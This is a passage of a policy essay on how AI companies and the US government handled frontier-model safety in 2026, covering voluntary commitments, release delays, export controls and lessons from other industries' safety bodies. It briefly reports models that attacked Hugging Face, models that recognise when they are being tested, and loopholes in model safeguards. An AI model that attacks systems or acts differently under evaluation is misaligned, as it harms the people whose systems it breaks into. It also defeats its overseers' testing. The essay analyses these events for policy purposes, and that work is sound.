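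Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This is a strong objection, because some of those people may have taken jobs at Anthropic or defended it to others because it had said it would stop. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it would break under pressure protects nobody, and in the race model a leader that pauses alone loses ground. The objection and the defence can both be right, and both support the view that competition limits how much safety a company will promise. Even Anthropic, which had one of the industry's best-known safety programmes, concluded that it couldn't commit to stopping alone.

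### Holding back Mythos

The best example of restraint by an AI company came six weeks after that revision. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large technology, security and finance organisations and some 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

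No threshold in the safety framework required Anthropic to do this. Hacking is not among the four dangers in the current policy's table. The company's leaders therefore used their own judgement, and they could have decided otherwise without breaking a promise.

OpenAI already had a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026. Ordinary customers get a version of the model that refuses many hacking requests, and security professionals who prove their identity get one that refuses fewer. This let OpenAI restrict access to its most dangerous features and still sell the model widely.

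By early May, only about four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and OpenAI had released it to paying customers. Anthropic was still restricting its Mythos models in September, when it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. But the US government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, so it is hard to tell how far the restrictions since then reflect the company's own caution rather than the government's. OpenAI's programme is a standing arrangement with no planned end date.

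Two companies adopted restricted access for security work, though they may have arrived at it separately. OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in withholding a whole model, and by mid-November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite the model's success against Zero Energy. Anthropic had said from the start that it eventually wanted to release models as capable as Mythos widely, once it had better safeguards. So the restraint mostly postponed general access to such abilities.

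Delay can still be very useful against dangers that people can fix permanently. Criminals can't exploit a software flaw that has already been repaired, so a month's head start for defenders may prevent many attacks even if every rival catches up. Delay helps much less with a danger that doesn't shrink over time, such as a model that might deceive its users. The announcement also alarmed the US government. Axios describes Mythos as the first model to trigger panic, and reports that the White House began to consider vetting new models before release. The company's voluntary decision may therefore have helped bring about compulsory limits on several developers.

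### A six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down again in November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that its main purposes were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused it. Eadicicco (2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

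A six-week delay is a serious setback if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", because it would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

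Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Amodei believes that examples like this can change rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff could encourage safety even while competition for customers discourages it. Caution would then be less of a disadvantage, without any outside body requiring it. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and his strategy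 as chief executive depends on this effect.

Amodei accepts that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. If the safest practices are still far from good enough, as he thinks, the gain in safety doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but it only partly answers him, because it would change the race only if a rival also delayed or at least didn't use the time to catch up.

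### Less time and later reports

Companies have also given safety work less than they promised or less than their staff wanted. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. A company can give safety work less than it announced when other teams want the same chips.

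The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had also cut the time for testing new models, giving some staff and outside testers only days, compared with the several months it used to allow. One tester of GPT-4 said that people had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation plausibly speeds up tests that a computer can run thousands of times, but it doesn't help with problems that people discover slowly.

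Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a September 2026 New York Times investigation that drew on OpenAI's internal emails. OpenAI executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Staff had warned about the security of the company's models months before some of those models attacked Hugging Face, but the company ignored the warnings. The weakness in this case was how managers responded, since staff had identified the danger early enough.

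Developers describe a model's tests and risks in a system card, also called a model card, but some cards have come late or not at all. In 2025 Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after launch. The companies may have run the tests anyway, but customers had to use the models without knowing whether they had.

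Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy, published in October 2024, found smaller lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the short deadline had encouraged rushed work. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both problems, but outsiders might never have known about them if it hadn't.

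OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is the clearest example of how quickly a rival's success can change a company's plans. Qi recounts that after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved resources from other planned products to speed up the response. Because the resources came from other products, the episode alone isn't evidence that OpenAI cut safety work.

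Late reports can undermine promises between rivals, which depend on each company being able to see what the others do. In Qi's model of competing launches, voluntary commitments can hold if they are public and companies can detect when a rival breaks them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two companies share a market worth 100 at each launch, and each earns 50 if both complete a promised period of testing. A company that skips the testing and launches first earns 70. Its rival then stops waiting too, and both earn 40 at every later launch.

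Breaking the promise earns a company an extra 20 in profit once but costs it 10 at each later launch, so it stops being worthwhile if the company expects more than two later launches. If the rival notices only after two early launches, the extra profit is 40, and keeping the promise is more profitable only if the company expects more than four further launches. Prompt system cards and outside audits help rivals discover broken promises sooner. Safety institutions can therefore make promises more stable even if they can't enforce them, provided the companies care about their future dealings with each other.

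### Scoring the 2023 promises

Individual lapses are weak evidence of how well companies keep their promises overall. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

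OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing, and companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of their defences. OpenAI's high score doesn't contradict the reports of hurried testing, since a company can publish a lot about tests that were too short. But a promise that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a rival, so low disclosure is a weakness in itself. The large differences between companies also suggest that signing the same document did not make them behave alike.

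### Staff who object

If outsiders can't check a promise, employees may be the only people who can tell whether the company is keeping it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

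The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that an attacker could use, and a well-meaning employee can mishandle them. But the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. Even if it acted fairly, employees who are unsure what they may tell outside evaluators now have a reason to say less. That would weaken outside testing, because evaluators learn a lot from talking with staff.

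Anthropic's policy lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate or to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must receive each risk report in full. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance had the right to the full report, but they now get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic made the change to protect sensitive information as it grew, which is reasonable, but fewer people can now spot a misleading omission.

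Employees can also leave. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut. Departures can hurt a company that competes for scarce researchers, so staff have more influence as a group than individually. But those who leave over safety are often the ones who argued for it inside the company, so each resignation may weaken later internal objections.

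### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, ten days before OpenAI announced the dismissals, six companies made a new set of promises. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its two pages set out four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

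1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its ability to help with cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
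4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying the companies are "really going to be policing each other".

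Rival AI companies have a motive to expose one another's failures, and they understand the technology better than most officials. But they can't see inside each other's laboratories, and a company that accused a rival of weak controls would invite questions about its own.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The outside audit is the accord's most useful part. All six companies accepted it together, so none should fall behind by paying for an audit. A company that had never let an auditor in would also learn something from it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

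Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in race dynamics. The accord offers little of that. None of its four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must delay a model. If an auditor finds that the controls don't work, the finding goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord sets no penalty if the board launches the model anyway.

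## When the US government restricted model releases in 2026

The White House accord left the AI companies to police one another, but the same administration had already kept models off the market that summer. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, and it persuaded OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. These events test whether a safety institution that can only report dangers can constrain developers indirectly, by influencing a body with the power to act. They count in favour of safety institutions only if the institutions' findings helped cause the government's decisions.

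### From a company's warning to an executive order

The sequence began with a finding by Anthropic's own testers. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from general release, some people dismissed this as publicity. AISI's tests made that harder to believe. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites AISI's finding that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take people about 20 hours.

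The US government first responded by asking for access to the new model. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that government agencies still wanted to know whether they could use the model. On 17 April, Amodei discussed access at the White House, which called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

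By the end of the month, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, according to AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026*, which cites Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal.

CAISI seemed to be gaining importance. In early May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, on a possible executive order. Hassett wanted future models to be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", and named Mythos as the first case.

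Hassett's remark is the best evidence for the indirect route, because a senior official publicly connected the planned order to a particular safety finding. But most of the credit belongs to Anthropic's staff. AISI's confirmation may have helped convince officials that the danger was real, but the evidence is circumstantial. The contribution of CAISI's evaluations is even harder to determine.

Competition then shaped the executive order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Trump feared this would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in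 March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait.

Some industry officials wanted testing limited to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks dropped his opposition after the government cut the proposed testing time by two-thirds, to 30 days, and Trump signed the order on 2 June.

### What the order created

The text of Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary process in three steps:

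1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

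The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than that. The process covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify just because it could help make a biological weapon.

A test result now had a formal role in the government's decisions, but CAISI did not gain. The order made the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for the process and required them only to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting.

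The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applied only to that section. Another clause preserved every power that departments already had by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Mythos 5

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Amodei a letter imposing export controls, the rules governing the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. The stated reason was fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models and that people could use them for cyber-attacks, according to Global Government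 Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic disabled access to both models.

The Brennan Center reports that the government apparently acted because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' safeguards, which foreign adversaries could use to find flaws in software. If so, a safety finding led a powerful body to remove a model from the market. But the finding came from a company, not a testing institution, and the government acted before it could have introduced the order's classified tests.

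The loophole can't be the whole explanation, because AISI had already found loopholes in every system covered by its Trends Report. If any loophole were enough, the government would have had to withdraw all of those systems. Officials may have worried more about this one because Mythos 5 was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may also have contributed, although allies of the administration denied it.

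Which company gave the warning also matters. Rivals have the skill and motive to find flaws in each other's models, which can be useful. But if reporting a flaw can take a competitor's best product off the market, companies may put more effort into finding rivals' flaws than into fixing their own.

In late June Lutnick allowed some organisations to use Mythos again, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would choose the organisations. The controls on both models ended on 1 July. Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before then.

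Anthropic seems to have made the repairs under compulsion, since it could not sell its best models otherwise. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether the repairs removed the danger or only satisfied the officials.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June but instead gave it to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman's announcement, which began "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

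This is much clearer evidence of a delay than anything AISI's voluntary tests have produced, because OpenAI disclosed its original plan, who asked it to change the plan, and when the model came out. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, so its own test results probably influenced the request. But the public doesn't know which result worried the officials, or what they learned in the next 13 days that changed their minds.

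OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress is probably right that OpenAI had noticed. Anthropic's 19 days off the market were fewer than the 30 the government could ask for under the order, but lost time was only part of the threat. A withdrawal also cuts off customers who have started to rely on a model, and a company can't know in advance how long it will last. A planned delay is much easier to manage, so a company may prefer it even if it takes longer.

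### Rules the public cannot read

In July the government extended its influence over who could use restricted models. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing the partners for their security programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing CNBC, that their choices now needed government approval. The White House still called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would centralise the decisions. Google, which had not faced a public restriction, said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

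The order required the government to design the voluntary framework by 1 August. Two days after the deadline, an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review what Forlini's sources described as the current draft, so the framework may not have been finished.

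Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The administration still kept the rules secret. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

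Publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it, but the government could withhold the test questions and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question mattered in practice in September, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

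### More power for the government, less for CAISI

CAISI's position worsened while the government's power grew. In April the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, soon after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, though it could still test them and share the results within the government.

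Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the ban on publishing and the removal of the web page, and complained that CAISI had refused to publish findings on how Chinese AI models manipulate content (Khanna, 2026). OpenAI wanted policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News, so not every developer was pressing to weaken it.

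Transformer wrote that the American system for vetting models had "little influence over real outcomes". That seems too strong for the government, which had just decided when people could use three major models, but it describes CAISI better. The government could have relied on CAISI's tests in private when it cleared GPT-5.6, but CAISI could no longer put public pressure on a developer, or on an official who ignored its results.

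NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. This gives companies a reason to keep working with the centre, but the centre now has to persuade officials who can stop it from speaking.

### Did the race slow down?

The restrictions applied to the use of finished models. As publicly described, neither the export controls nor the request to OpenAI stopped a company from training its next model. A developer could lose sales while officials examined its latest model and still progress towards a more capable one.

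OpenAI's release dates show no lasting slowdown. GPT-5.5 was on sale by early May, GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, the first GPT-6 models on 22 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The gaps were at least nine weeks, then almost eleven, then about eight. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 by June and Mythos 5.1 in September. There are few releases to compare, and some were bigger advances than others, so a delay of a week or two could easily go unnoticed, though a large effect should be visible.

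Hacking ability, the government's main concern, also kept growing quickly. The new models that spring were already ahead of the trend AISI had estimated in February. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation the government delayed, never solved the Zero Energy test, but by November two newer OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The government may have given defenders some extra time, but they soon had to defend against much better models.

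The restrictions could also have changed who was ahead in the race. In the race model, a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer safety precautions without losing it, so delaying only the most careful developer could do harm. The government restricted OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic, so Anthropic's disadvantage was brief. Neither measure applied to Chinese developers, who, according to Axios, were also trying to match Mythos. But closed models have a four-to-seven-month lead at hacking over open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Even if a 19-day restriction had stopped development as well as sales, it would have used up only 9% to 16% of that lead.

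Sacks thought the delays still did too much harm. In late June he warned that the United States had set out to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". His objection would be stronger against a long review or a limit on training than against delays of two or three weeks.

A review could change the race more if it rewarded safety. Suppose the government examines models for up to 30 days but clears those with good safeguards sooner. If Larch's better safeguards get its model cleared in 10 days while Alder's takes the full 30, Larch gains 20 days on its rival. Companies would then have a commercial reason to prepare their safeguards before the review.

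This works only if clearance depends on safety and the companies know which safeguards count. Participating companies may know this, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply the framework consistently. Where officials have wide discretion, a company may also be able to get a faster decision by lobbying. The Brennan Center points out that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while asking his administration for exemptions from regulation. That doesn't show that any donation affected a release, but a company that believed donations could help would have less reason to invest in safeguards.

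### A licensing system in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without a law. The administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when a model can be released. In his view, these steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone.

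Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never explicitly gave the president this power and that the public can't see how he uses it. A president could give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other's, or approve a model from a company his family had invested in and hold back a competitor's. These abuses are hypothetical, but the secrecy would make them hard to detect.

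Others had made related criticisms in June. Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and court review. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* added that companies would struggle to contest decisions made inside an intelligence agency.

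"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for permission before launching it. It is less clear that every developer needs permission. No major developer is known to have refused a government request and launched anyway, so the government's response to a refusal can only be inferred from Anthropic's case. The word also suggests a more orderly process than the one that existed, because licence applicants can normally read the requirements and appeal a rejection.

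Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. They contradicted the impression the disclaimer gave but not its wording, because the order did not change the Commerce Department's existing powers. A future administration could therefore keep the same promise about licensing and still restrict another model in the same way.

In May, before the order, Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could legally force companies to submit to vetting. They considered three laws and thought none was a secure basis for compulsory testing. One was the Defense Production Act, which Joe Biden had used in 2023 to make developers of the largest models share test results. The government later restricted models using export controls, which were not among the three laws, without first making testing compulsory.

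Ball and Frazier proposed that companies voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell CISA. If CISA's director judged that a serious incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and businesses find and fix their weaknesses. The finding would give defenders a head start even though nobody could block the model.

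That is a sensible use of a tester that cannot constrain developers, but it depends on whether CISA can act quickly, and the Brennan Center reports that the agency has lost a third of its staff. Ball and Frazier also argued that companies would cooperate because a voluntary system was the best way to avoid a compulsory one. Anthropic's experience weakens that argument, because the government restricted its models even though the company had worked with CAISI on its safeguards in 2025 and had publicly warned about Mythos.

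Daniel Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposed formal government vetting altogether in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). Lyons mainly objected to the comparison with medicines. A drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, whereas a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests in ways its developer can't predict. A certificate of safety could therefore give people false confidence. Large companies could also afford approval more easily than start-ups, which would reduce competition.

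The warning about false confidence is sound, especially now that models often pick up signs that they are being tested. It is a reason not to promise that a model is safe, but a review can still find a specific danger and delay the release until someone has dealt with it. The concern about start-ups applies mainly to a broad licensing system. The 2026 order was meant for the few models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and a developer could ask the government whether its model was one of them.

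Lyons also argued that Anthropic had handled Mythos responsibly without any government mandate, and that lawsuits would give other companies a reason to do the same. Anthropic's restraint limited access to its own model but couldn't stop OpenAI from selling the equally capable GPT-5.5. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, which is a problem if the harm is an attack on a payment network or a hospital.

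The opposite criticism is that the order was too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it had created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The order provided tests, a threshold and a 30-day review period, but did not settle what would happen if the period ended before the testers had finished, or if a company disagreed with their findings.

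That article appeared on 5 June, a week before the export controls showed that the government could compel a company without a mandatory framework. The government now seems to lack legal limits more than it lacks power over developers. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but only with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Such a law would let a company argue in court that the evidence against its model was too weak, and the government would then have to say which tests it had relied on.

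## How bodies without enforcement power changed behaviour in other industries

By late 2026 the US government could keep a model off the market, but CAISI, which tested the models, could no longer publish its assessments. Three American bodies in other industries had nearly the opposite powers. They could not compel anyone, but they could show their findings to people whose opinion mattered, and companies often changed as a result. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) crash-tests cars, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants.

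### Recommendations that need an answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It works out the probable cause and recommends changes to whoever is best placed to make them, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a railway, but they don't have to follow its recommendations.

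In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, so a nut had unscrewed in flight and the pilot had lost control. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its manual so that mechanics replace the ring whenever they repair the mechanism or take it apart. It also warned operators about unapproved seals that made the mechanism harder to assemble correctly. The NTSB closed its recommendations on both issues in April 2026.

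The US Department of Transportation, which includes the regulators of airlines, railways and roads, can refuse a safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, but it must reply. A federal law, *49 USC 1135*, gives the secretary of transportation 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse it. The department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for urgent recommendations and tells the department's agencies to send regular updates on those still open.

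Most recipients of safety recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) follow them. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the acceptance rate stayed between 80% and 83% from 1988 to 2008, and the NTSB (2019) reported that it was still above 80% a decade later. In 2025, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptably resolved and 12 as unacceptably resolved (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*).

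The 2025 figures look better than they should because they leave out recommendations that are still open. At the end of that year, federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable. During the year, they resolved only 36 recommendations to its satisfaction.

Some regulators are also much less responsive than the average suggests. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 25 years of recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found that in nearly a quarter of cases, the NTSB either judged the FAA's action unacceptable or replaced the recommendation after another crash. The railway regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations, according to an analysis covered in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

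The FAA must answer the NTSB's safety recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to bring all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The FAA replied that its existing approach and a new rule on safety management were enough. In 2025 the NTSB closed the recommendation, judging the FAA's response unacceptable, and published both sides' reasoning. Congress and the public could see what the FAA had refused to do, but the exception for some air tours remained.

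Even a major disaster doesn't guarantee action on a safety body's recommendations. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the secretary of transportation acted immediately on the first urgent recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The final report, a year later, made 50 more. Six months later, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy credited Congress with "significant, historic steps" but complained that many serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

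### A crash test that changed car design

Insurance companies fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012 virtually every new car earned a good rating in its older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. But people were still dying in crashes where only the front corner hit a tree or another car. These crashes often miss the main part of the frame that absorbs the force. IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test, which drives 25% of the car's width into a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour.

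In the first results, only three of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars earned a good or acceptable rating, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 were among four rated poor (Insurance Journal, 2012). *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models to do better in the test. In eight models compared before and after the changes, the car's structure pushed 6 to 45 centimetres less far into the space around the driver.

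When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began its small overlap front crash test, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023 virtually all earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for factors such as vehicle weight and driver age. The benefit is probably larger in the corner crashes that the test imitates, but federal crash data don't identify those separately.

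Carmakers might have made some of these improvements anyway. IIHS (2026) makes a much larger claim, that its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, but this estimate assumes that the share of good-rated cars would never have risen without the tests.

Some carmakers improved only the side of the car that IIHS tested, which is the best evidence that the test itself caused the redesigns. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, and it introduced a passenger-side test in 2017. By 2023 nearly every car did well on both sides.

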